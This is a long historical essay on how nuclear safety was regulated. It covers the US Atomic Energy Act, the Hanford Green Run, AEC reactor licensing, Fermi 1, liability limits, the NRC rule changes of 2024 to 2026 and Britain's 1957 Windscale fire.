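None of the act's twenty-one sections is devoted to safety, which is covered only in scattered provisions on other subjects. The commission could set any standards it deemed "necessary or desirable" to protect health and reduce danger to life or property. Its contracts had to include whatever health provisions it chose. The act was stricter about outsiders, barring the commission from giving radioactive material to any applicant who was not equipped to follow its safety standards.

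The act did not require anyone to set standards for the commission's own plants, warn people who lived near them, or consult a state before choosing a test site. Its definition of a "person" subject to the law excluded the commission and its officers when they acted within their duties. A contractor that broke a safety regulation could face two years in prison for an ordinary offence, but only if the commission had written the regulation.

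The commission sometimes used its discretion well. Soon after taking over in 1947, it reviewed safety at its plants, and its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". The most urgent problem was iodine-131 from Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state. ACHRE found that Hanford had released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air between 1944 and 1947. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.) By 1949, filters and longer cooling of the fuel had cut daily emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak, although nobody outside the programme had forced the commission to act.

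The same discretion allowed the commission to keep quiet. In 1948 a member of the Los Alamos staff reported changes in the blood counts of ten workers. The commission's insurance branch warned that publishing the report could have "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees" and urged careful study before making it public. At Dugway in Utah, the Army carried out 65 tests of radiological weapons between 1949 and 1952, scattering about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum. A panel of outside experts reviewed the safety of the tests. ACHRE judged that the panel dealt responsibly with serious questions, though its chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was a strong advocate of the weapons. The panel worried, among other things, that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters might discover the site.

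In December 1950, the commission chose a bombing range in Nevada for domestic bomb tests. According to Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, the Defense Department and the General Advisory Committee approved the choice, and testing began the next month. The site was about 65 miles from Las Vegas. After the Trinity test, Stafford Warren had advised that nobody should live within 150 miles of a test site, but no law required the commission to follow his advice or to explain why it had not.

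### The Green Run

An experiment at Hanford in December 1949 is the clearest example of what this meant for neighbours. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, and the Air Force wanted to estimate how much plutonium the Soviets were making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases, which aircraft might detect. On earlier flights around Hanford, instruments could not track the gases for more than two miles because the plant's emissions had fallen too low. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which operated Hanford, agreed to increase the emissions for one night.

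To extract plutonium, workers dissolve uranium fuel from a reactor in acid, which lets iodine gas escape up the chimney. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so Hanford normally stored the fuel for 90 days or more before dissolving it. For the test it stored the fuel for only 16 days, so the fuel was still "green". The 74-day difference is a little over nine halvings, so the fuel held roughly 600 times as much iodine-131 as usual. The operators also switched off the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90 per cent of the iodine from the exhaust.

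The release began on the night of 2 December. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet from Congress's audit office, reports that scientists had predicted a release of about 4,060 curies of iodine but recorded about 7,800. A later recalculation raised the figure to 11,000. The weather was unsuitable, and the gas lingered near the ground for days. Jack Healy of Hanford's radiation safety staff recalled that he made the decision to go ahead himself, without pressure from the Air Force. Another official told GAO that the AEC had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had made the decision.

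Iodine levels in some plants near Hanford were up to 400 times the permanent limit under local rules, and levels in animal thyroids reached about 80 times their limit. Contamination extended from Kettle Falls in northern Washington to Klamath Falls in southern Oregon, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*. Nobody told the residents, and GAO found no sign that anyone had estimated their doses at the time.

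The release probably did little damage to health. ACHRE judged its effects on the public to be quite limited, and it was only about one per cent of what Hanford had emitted in its worst years. But the planners could not have known this, because scientists had not yet learned that children absorb most of their iodine by drinking milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk negligible, yet wrote the same month that his safety staff would resist another release.

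The experiment broke no limit on emissions because none existed. Iodine-131 was a "byproduct material" under the act, so the commission had the power to set a limit, but it was also a partner in the test. A statutory limit might not have stopped the release, since Congress would probably have allowed exceptions for defence, and a limit written in 1946 would not have accounted for contaminated milk. Requiring approval from someone with no stake in the result would have been more useful, because the planners would have had to explain to a sceptic why they were confident about food supplies they had not studied.

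Defenders of the secrecy could reasonably argue that the Soviet Union might have hidden its plants better if it had known what the Air Force was looking for. ACHRE accepted this but distinguished between keeping the purpose of a release secret and keeping the release itself secret. Officials could have warned farmers of a hazard without mentioning aircraft or Soviet plutonium. The value of the intelligence is also doubtful. A 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium plants mentioned the Green Run only in a list of occasions when a particular instrument was used.

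The public learned of the experiment in 1986, after local activists had pressed the Department of Energy to release 19,000 pages of documents on Hanford's early years. By then many residents did not believe official statements about radiation. ACHRE feared that even a flawless federal health study would not reassure them.

### The international alternative

Congress wrote the act while the United States was proposing to give much of this power to an international body. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including Oppenheimer, to work out how international control could function. They published their report in March.

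The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving safer work such as medical research to individual nations. A plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so if a treaty let countries keep such plants, inspectors would have to judge the intentions of governments that had strong reasons to deceive them. Under the proposal, inspection would be much simpler because any national enrichment plant would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own.

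Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons, then settle controls. At the end of December the UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

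Critics of Baruch blame the plan's failure on the veto clause, which let the Soviet Union reject the plan without discussing ownership. The order of the steps was probably a greater obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Americans would not give up their advantage in exchange for a promise. Stalin had also ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. Probably no wording would have persuaded him to stop, although a more generous American offer might have shown whether he would.

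Buck notes that the domestic act borrowed the international plan's idea of putting development, production and control in one agency. But an international owner would have had member states watching it, while the AEC had mainly the Joint Committee. Congress also provided that any later treaty would override the act. However, the act forbade sharing even industrial atomic information with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, which it never did.

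### Results

Civilians kept authority over nuclear weapons in the early Cold War. When the armed services asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, Truman refused. The services gained physical custody over the following decade and held most of the stockpile by the early 1960s, but the decision to use a weapon stayed with the president.

Civilian control did not make the programme less military, and those who had wanted a civilian commission mainly to restrain the arms race got little of what they wanted. Lilienthal, the first chairman, had hoped to develop peaceful uses but found that weapons took most of the commission's resources. After the Soviet test, the General Advisory Committee recommended against a crash effort to build a hydrogen bomb, while the Joint Committee strongly supported one. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The Korean War began that summer and led to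 a three-year, three-billion-dollar expansion of the plants. The stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than a thousand in 1953.

The act's only review date, the end of the first commissioners' terms in August 1948, had little effect. In July 1948, Congress extended the terms to June 1950.

The most damaging leaks happened before the 1946 act. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the plutonium design that Fuchs had passed on in 1945. Prosecutors used the Espionage Act of 1917, which already covered spies, to charge Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were executed in 1953 for wartime atomic espionage. The 1946 act mostly added control over everyone else, including scientists who had no wish to help Moscow. It may have denied later information to the Soviet Union, though nobody can measure how much.

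The Act damaged relations with Britain. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Churchill and Roosevelt had secretly agreed to continue cooperating after the war. Most of Congress knew nothing of these promises when it banned exchanging information with any foreign government or supplying one with fissile material. McMahon later told Churchill that he would not have pressed for such a law if he had known. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only after Congress amended the law in 1958.

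### The Joint Committee and the locks on the bombs

By the late 1950s the United States had placed nuclear weapons at allied bases across Europe. The law still forbade giving them to foreign governments, so American soldiers formally kept custody of bombs that allied pilots would drop in a war. In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, toured the bases to see how this worked. Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, went with them.

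Agnew later described allied fighter aircraft standing ready on a runway with American bombs attached. The only American custodian in sight was a young soldier with a rifle, who was unsure what to do if someone tried to take off. The committee doubted that this was custody as the law intended it. It also worried that a rebellious officer or a panicking pilot could start a nuclear war.

Agnew took the problem to engineers at Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the non-nuclear parts of weapons. They built a coded switch that kept the arming circuit disconnected until somebody entered the right number. A thief would still have the fissile material but could not simply set off the bomb. The committee sent its findings to President Kennedy in February 1961, and in June 1962 he ordered such locks, known as permissive action links, for the weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. Some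 officers objected that the codes might not arrive in time during an attack.

Fred Iklé, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had already recommended combination locks in 1958, but the armed services had not adopted them. The committee inspected the bombs in Europe with an expert and reported to the president, who could order the locks installed. Its members could do this because the 1946 act gave them a right to information, a staff, and control over the commission's legislation. They used these powers less often on behalf of people living near the plants, although the commission's duty to keep the committee informed covered Hanford as well as the bombs in Europe.

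## Civilian reactors in the United States, 1947 to 1974: a legal duty to regulate as little as possible

In June 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a panel of outside experts, to judge the dangers of the government's reactors. The physicist Edward Teller chaired it for six years. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), friends of his who wanted faster progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. Teller thought a single reactor failure could endanger a whole city, so designers could not rely on learning from failures as engineers usually do. His committee therefore asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and provide equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if they could, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate.

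The first engineer on the committee thought safeguards should be based on experience, though there was very little to draw on, and he resigned after one meeting. The AEC's commissioners valued the committee's frankness, but they decided how to weigh safety against the needs of the programme without asking for its advice.

### From distance to containment

By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for how much land the operator should control around a reactor:

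R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that the reactor had no containment building and that half of its fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, escaped in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and for time to evacuate, but a person at the edge of the zone would still receive about 300 roentgens, a dose that kills some people.

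The required radius in miles was one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A small reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat (10,000 kilowatts) needed a radius of one mile. A reactor of 3,000 megawatts, typical of the large plants that utilities were ordering by the late 1960s, would have needed 17.3 miles, a circle of about 940 square miles, which is nearly the land area of Rhode Island. No utility could buy that much land for each plant, and utilities also wanted to build near their customers to save on transmission lines.

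Engineers worked around the problem by enclosing the reactor in a gas-tight shell. General Electric set the precedent in the early 1950s, when it housed a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel structure. Nearly all American power reactors designed after that had some form of containment.

Containment buildings greatly reduced the AEC's estimate of how much radioactivity an accident would release. In 1960 its staff and advisers agreed to assume that a meltdown would release about 16 per cent of the fission products into the containment building, which would leak 0.1 per cent of its contents a day. On those figures, about 0.016 per cent of the fission products would reach the open air on the first day, roughly one three-thousandth of the release assumed in the 1948 formula.

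Until 1962 the AEC judged each site separately. At Elk River in Minnesota, the company behind a small plant calculated in 1958 that a person at the boundary could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid in the eight hours after a meltdown. (The rem replaced the roentgen as a measure of biological effect.) The advisers thought the estimate was much too high but accepted the site provided that the containment met its leak limit and the company acquired more land. When the AEC proposed general distances in 1959, companies objected that the public would remember any published number and that it would be hard to change. The AEC withdrew the proposal.

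The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) finally adopted a rule that replaced the single radius with three distances, according to an AEC explanation in the files of its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Normally nobody would live in the exclusion area next to the reactor. A small number of people could live in the surrounding zone if they could leave quickly, and densely populated centres had to be farther away still. An AEC draft gave a 1,500-megawatt reactor an exclusion distance of 0.7 miles, an evacuation distance of 13.3 miles and a distance of 17.7 miles from the nearest city. The 1948 formula would have put everything within 12.2 miles of such a reactor under the operator's control.

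The new distances depended on the containment holding. Regulators planned for a "maximum credible accident", in which a large cooling pipe breaks and the fuel melts but the containment stays intact. They knew they might have overlooked something worse, but planning for the worst conceivable accident would have ruled out any site within hundreds of miles of a city.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

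Rivalry with the Soviet Union helped persuade Congress to keep atomic energy in government hands in 1946 and then to let private companies in in 1954. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), energy forecasts showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Officials worried more about prestige. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the race.

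The new act let companies own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. The AEC now had three jobs: making weapons, encouraging a civilian industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. Some members of the Joint Committee had considered giving the last job to a separate agency. But there were too few reactor specialists to staff two agencies, and a separate regulator might have worked at cross-purposes with the developers of an immature technology. The conflict of interest in having one agency both promote and regulate the industry seemed minor by comparison.

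In section 104 of the act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Congress gave the instruction to regulate lightly three times, for licences for medical reactors, research reactors, and reactors meant to demonstrate that a design had practical value. For demonstration reactors, Congress told the AEC to impose "the minimum amount of such regulations and terms of license" that would let the agency meet its duties to protect security and public health.

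Section 103 covered ordinary commercial licences and had no such instruction. But the AEC could not issue a licence under it until it had formally found that a type of reactor was of practical value, and it had not done so by the time Congress dropped the requirement in December 1970. For sixteen years, therefore, companies built even large commercial plants under a provision meant for development projects.

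The wording still allowed strict rules where safety required them. It probably mattered most to officials who wanted a new requirement and had to show it was necessary with little operating experience to cite.

The commissioners were already inclined to regulate lightly. Early in 1955, during a discussion of how to organise regulation, Willard Libby told his colleagues that "our great hazard" was that atomic energy would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". He was sure that nuclear power was practicable but unsure whether it would arrive "in our lifetime". Mazuzan and Walker say that many people at the AEC felt the same way. Later that year, the AEC moved its reactor hazards staff of one engineer, one physicist and two secretaries into a new licensing division, which also helped companies that wanted to enter the industry.

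### Licensing in two steps

A company that wanted to build a reactor first applied for a construction permit. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had succeeded Teller's committee in 1953, reviewed the application, and the commissioners then decided whether to grant the permit. The company did not need a finished design, but the AEC needed "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". Once the plant was complete, the company applied for an operating licence, and the AEC checked whether the plant met all the agency's safety requirements.

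The gap between the two steps gave researchers time to answer open questions, but by the time the AEC had the answers, the company would have spent millions of dollars. The procedure therefore built in Collingridge's dilemma, because refusing a reactor was cheapest when the regulators knew least about it. AEC officials conceded that people could reasonably object to the arrangement, but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly.

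### The Power Reactor Development Company

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on the shore of Lake Erie and within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The company had chosen a fast breeder, which is cooled by liquid sodium and turns ordinary uranium into more fuel than it burns. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors.

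Part of the core of the AEC's small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho had melted less than two months earlier. Scientists there wanted to know why, in some conditions, the reactor's power tended to rise as it got hotter, when in a stable reactor it should fall. On 29 November 1955 they ran it with greatly reduced cooling, knowing that the fuel might melt. When ordered to shut it down, the operator used the slower of two methods. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast control, but the whole episode lasted only two seconds, and part of the fuel melted. Investigators later concluded that the fuel rods had bowed in the heat.

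The advisory committee reviewed the Michigan design on 3 June 1956. Three days later its chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. The committee had also seen no evidence that it was unsafe. It asked for more experiments on how the reactor would behave as it heated up, and for evidence that a melting core could not fall together into a new critical mass and burst the containment. It also wanted the AEC to put more effort into a second, larger breeder in Idaho, but the Idaho reactor would not run until 1959, about when the company hoped to start its own.

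Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on the project, was among the optimists. He expected the experiments to answer the questions people had already thought of. But he worried about the lack of a prototype, because new technologies always brought surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail". He also thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the project's national importance could justify.

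The dispute became public by accident later in June, when Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, was trying to convince a House committee that private industry was making progress. He mentioned that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although his staff was still reviewing its application. The next day Murray told the same committee about the advisers' doubts. The Joint Committee asked for the advisers' report, but the AEC would share it only if the members kept it confidential, and they refused. The AEC would not give the governor of Michigan a copy.

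On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit, with Murray against, and added the word "conditional" to it. Commissioner Harold Vance said that the AEC would ordinarily issue a permit only if it was satisfied about safety. By his account, it did not yet have the reasonable assurance that its test required, and getting it might take some time, but waiting "might delay a very important program".

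Chet Holifield, who had just co-sponsored a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, accused Strauss of acting in a "reckless and arrogant manner". The Joint Committee was condemning the AEC's haste while pressing it to move faster. The Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether Congress should split the agency. They advised against it, again because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit. Instead, in 1957 Congress made the advisory committee a statutory body, ordered the AEC to publish that committee's reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it wanted.

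Three labour unions, including Walter Reuther's United Automobile Workers, challenged the permit. They argued that the AEC had to settle safety before construction, because it would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent its money. A federal appeals court agreed in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan held that the AEC could wait until the operating licence to make its definitive finding on safety. He wrote that the company was building at its own risk and that the Court would not presume that the AEC would neglect its duty because of the money at stake. In dissent, Justice William Douglas called this a "light-hearted approach" to an exceptionally dangerous process.

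The reactor, which the company named Fermi 1, started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising its power, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and fuel melted in two assemblies. The operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and no significant radioactivity escaped from the plant. The reactor ran again from 1970, but in 1972 the AEC refused to extend its licence.

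In the AEC's favour, the accident its advisers had feared most, a sudden new chain reaction in melted fuel, did not happen. But this was a mild test because the reactor was running far below full power. Designers had added the plate late, to keep melted fuel from collecting into a critical mass, and it was the kind of detail Brooks had warned about. A prototype in the Idaho desert might have exposed the fault first.

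### WASH-740 and the limit on liability

In 1956 the Joint Committee asked the AEC how much damage a reactor accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York answered in March 1957 with a report called WASH-740. WASH-740 considered a hypothetical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles from a city of a million people. The reactor was near the end of its fuel cycle, when its core would hold the most fission products. In the worst case, half of these escaped, as in the 1948 formula.

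Depending on the size of the release and the weather, the results ranged from no deaths to 3,400, from no injuries to 43,000, and from half a million dollars of property damage to $7 billion. People could die up to 15 miles away, about twice the seven-mile radius that would have been cleared around such a reactor under the 1948 formula. Nobody knew how likely the worst case was. Specialists who were willing to guess gave figures between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor each year.

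Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than they offered any other industry but less than 1 per cent of the worst damage estimate in WASH-740, $7 billion. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that his company would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois if Congress did not provide more. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in August 1957, added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8 per cent of the WASH-740 estimate. Anderson had picked the federal figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". For damage above the cap, victims would have to rely on Congress to approve more money.

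Supporters could argue that the act guaranteed a fund for victims, whereas a bankrupt utility might have paid them very little. But it also removed much of the industry's financial reason to worry about the worst accidents. Companies called such accidents extremely unlikely but would not insure against them themselves. Walker and Wellock describe the act as regulatory in effect but largely promotional in motive. From 1975 Congress moved the cost to the industry by making reactor owners contribute after an accident, and the total available has since grown to about $16 billion.

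### How the dual mandate lost credibility

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price, at a loss, to show utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Reactor orders then rose sharply. Before Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 per cent.

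The larger reactors weakened the assumption that had allowed the shorter distances. Fission products keep giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and a bigger core gives off more. If the cooling failed, the fuel might melt through the steel vessel and then through the concrete floor of the containment building. In October 1967 an AEC task force led by the reactor expert William Ergen called this unlikely, but acknowledged that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling did. Safety now depended heavily on pumps and pipes that hardly anyone had tested under realistic conditions.

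The AEC had begun planning a test reactor for this purpose in the early 1960s, but it diverted money from the project to the breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model with an electrically heated core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked its path, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict that emergency cooling would work, though it did not prove that the cooling would fail, because the model was very different from a real reactor. The AEC tried to keep the news from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, partly because it was seeking support for the breeder.

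The AEC had already suppressed less favourable figures. In 1964 it asked Brookhaven to update WASH-740 for larger reactors, and the draft estimates reached 45,000 deaths. The AEC never published them, and the papers came out only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue. In 1972 and 1973, at long public hearings on emergency cooling, some of the AEC's own specialists said they doubted its rules. Critics could now make their case by showing that the agency vouching for the plants had hidden evidence while promoting them, without having to show that the plants were dangerous.

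Walker and Wellock, who wrote as historians for the AEC's successor, credit the AEC with using the available science carefully in its early rules, and note that it never promised the public that accidents could not happen. They do not accuse it of ignoring safety. In their view, a reactor under construction was visible proof of progress, while officials could assume that someone would solve an open safety question later.

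Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. From January 1975 the NRC regulated civilian reactors, while a separate energy agency took over weapons and the promotion of nuclear power. One reason was mistrust of the AEC, and another was the oil embargo of 1973, which led the White House to want a single agency to develop every source of energy. The White House could not easily put a safety regulator inside such an agency. The shortage of specialists, which had justified the dual mandate in 1954 and again in 1956, was no longer a strong objection to separating regulation from promotion.

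### Too little regulation, or too much?

People who think American nuclear regulation was too weak can point to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which about half of a reactor's core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived among the NRC's staff, even though promotion and regulation had been separated.

People who think regulation became too strict can point to the many changes the NRC ordered to plants already under construction, which made the plants slower and more expensive to finish. In a 2025 executive order, President Trump noted that utilities had completed 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation.

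The dates weaken this second argument. Orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, after growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about four years to license and more than a decade to build, and much of the delay came from unfinished designs and trouble with contractors. Regulation probably added to the cost of nuclear power without being the main reason utilities stopped ordering reactors.

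A regulator can burden builders and still miss the important dangers. In the late 1960s, one utility executive called the AEC's licensing process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition", when the AEC could not yet say whether emergency cooling worked.

### The return of minimum regulation, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. One provision required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The wording is close to Libby's 1955 complaint, but it applied to an agency whose only job was to regulate.

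Trump's order of 23 May 2025, Executive Order 14300, went further. It criticised the NRC for guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the domestic and geopolitical harm of doing so, and set an eighteen-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* describes the order as also requiring a complete revision of the agency's rules and guidance, with final versions due within eighteen months. In March 2026, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* reported that officials expected to have 21 proposed rules out by July and to meet the final deadline of 23 November.

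The NRC had finished several rules by the deadline, but it had proposed its broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight only on 11 September, according to Newsroom America. Three of the other changes affect safeguards that date from the 1950s or from the 1974 split.

The NRC has made public hearings faster and more flexible. In April it loosened the procedure for the hearings it must hold even when nobody objects, a duty that dates from the 1957 law. When somebody does object, a rule published in November sets time limits of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), hearings will no longer wait for the staff to finish its technical review. Objectors may therefore have to argue their case before they have seen the staff's full analysis. The NRC points out that applicants must still meet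 the same safety standards.

Another rule, in force from 25 November, lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised. This can spare the NRC from repeating good work, but it also means that some of the safety evidence will come from departments that are trying to get reactors built. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that opponents such as the Union of Concerned Scientists feared the rule could bypass independent oversight, while the NRC said it would still review every design itself. There is some doubt about whether it can. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks".

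The third change affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had questioned the Michigan breeder. Trump's order required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) summarises a rule published on 17 November, under which the committee will concentrate on novel or noteworthy safety questions. The NRC will no longer have to send it applications to renew licences. The committee will also stop regularly reviewing the agency's safety research and lose its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule.

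The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, and a small panel may well do better spending its time on unfamiliar designs than on routine renewals. The risk is that someone outside the committee will more often decide what counts as novel. The plate that blocked the coolant at Fermi 1 would hardly have looked important enough to refer to the committee. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026.

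## Britain's Windscale reactors, 1946 to 1959: a regulator created after a fire

The Atomic Energy Act 1946 gave Britain's Minister of Supply, whose department equipped the armed forces, the general duty to "promote and control" atomic energy. Parliament left this dual mandate to one minister, without setting up a commission or an equivalent of the American Joint Committee. Section 10 let the minister forbid anyone to mine uranium, or to build or run an atomic plant, without a licence, as the opposition lawyer Frank Soskice pointed out in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1959). This power hardly mattered for the first decade, because the state ran every reactor in the country and did not license itself.

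In January 1947, after Congress ended American cooperation, a few ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. Parliament learned of this in May 1948 from a brief answer to a question. To make the plutonium, engineers led by Christopher Hinton built two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the Cumberland coast. The first started up in October 1950 and the second in June 1951.

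In 1954 Parliament transferred the programme to a public corporation, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*, Hinton sat on its first board as head of the Industrial Group, alongside John Cockcroft for research and William Penney for weapons. The Atomic Energy Authority Act 1954 gave the Authority an absolute duty to prevent radiation from causing injury or damage, so it had to pay even for an unavoidable accident. Other ministers had to authorise its discharges of waste, but no outside inspector checked its reactors. Reginald Maudling, the minister who later took the licensing bill through the Commons, told members that the government had laid down no code for building or operating them safely.

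### Reactors built to a weapons timetable

The American plutonium reactors at Hanford used river water for cooling. In such a reactor the water absorbs some neutrons, so the chain reaction can speed up if the water is lost. The Americans had built theirs in a desert. Hinton's engineers could not find a British site that was remote enough and had enough pure water, so they chose air cooling for the piles. This removed the danger of losing water and promised faster construction.

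Fans cooled each Windscale reactor by blowing air once through the core and out of a 120-metre chimney. If anything in the core caught fire, the fans would feed it oxygen and carry the smoke outside. A sealed circuit of pressurised gas would have been safer, but it would have taken longer to develop, and the government wanted plutonium for a test in 1952.

Cockcroft insisted on filters after hearing about radioactive particles near a reactor at Oak Ridge during a visit to the United States. The builders had already started on the chimneys, so they had to put the filters at the top, where they were awkward and expensive to install. Some of the staff called them Cockcroft's Folly. In 1957 the filters caught much of the solid material from the fire, but most of the iodine vapour passed through.

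The fuel also needed late changes. Each uranium rod sat in an aluminium can with fins to carry away heat, and shortly before the first pile was due to start, the designers realised that the aluminium would absorb too many neutrons. According to Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian (quoted in Lowry 2017), workers trimmed a sixteenth of an inch from each of a million fins by hand in three weeks.

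After Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well, the Authority also used the piles to make materials besides plutonium. Staff loaded cartridges of lithium-magnesium alloy to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and others containing bismuth to produce polonium for bomb triggers. These cartridges absorbed neutrons, so staff added slightly enriched uranium to keep the reaction going. The alloy burned easily, and the piles had not been designed to hold it.

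### Wigner energy

The piles contained graphite to slow down neutrons, because slower neutrons are more likely to split uranium atoms. When neutrons hit the graphite, they also knock carbon atoms out of place in the crystal. The displaced atoms store energy, somewhat like a compressed spring. This is called Wigner energy, after the physicist Eugene Wigner, who predicted the effect. In a hot reactor many of the atoms soon slip back into place, but the graphite at Windscale ran cool enough for the energy to build up.

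If the graphite gets hot enough, the displaced atoms return to their places and release the stored energy as heat. That heat can free more atoms nearby, so the release may spread by itself. Operators discovered this in 1952, when temperatures rose unexpectedly in a pile they had shut down.

From then on the operators released the energy deliberately, at intervals. They stopped the main fans, ran the pile at low power until the graphite began to heat itself, and shut down the chain reaction. If all went well, the release spread through the core and died away, and they could cool the pile and restart it. If some areas did not release their energy, the operators sometimes heated the pile again.

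To carry out a Wigner release safely, the operators needed to know the temperature throughout the core. Each pile had more than 3,000 fuel channels but only a few dozen thermometers, which the designers had placed where the core was hottest in normal running. Other parts could be hotter during a release. The operators also had no detailed manual for the procedure.

### The fire of October 1957

On the evening of Monday 7 October, the operators began a release in Pile No. 1. By the next morning some of the thermometers showed falling temperatures, so they thought the release was dying out too early and heated the pile a second time. Penney's inquiry later judged that they had done this too soon and too fast, and that the second heating had probably burst a can of uranium, which then began to burn slowly in the air. Some later analysts have suspected a lithium-magnesium cartridge instead.

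For two days the rising temperatures looked like part of the release. On Thursday 10 October the operators let more air through the core to cool it, which fed the fire. Instruments near the filters showed radioactivity leaving the chimney. That afternoon workers opened a plug in the wall of the reactor and saw fuel glowing red.

Workers used steel rods to push undamaged fuel out of the surrounding channels to make a firebreak, but the damaged cartridges had swollen and jammed. Early on Friday they tried carbon dioxide, which had no effect. That left water, which can react with very hot metal to produce hydrogen and could have caused an explosion. They turned the hoses on at 8.55 a.m. The flames did not die down until Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, had the fans shut off about an hour later. They kept water running through the pile for another day.

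According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1957), the Authority warned the chief constable shortly after midnight, before using the water, that there might be an emergency, and told workers to stay indoors and wear face masks. It gave people living nearby no such instruction. Frank Anderson, a local MP, complained that many hours had passed before the public knew of the accident.
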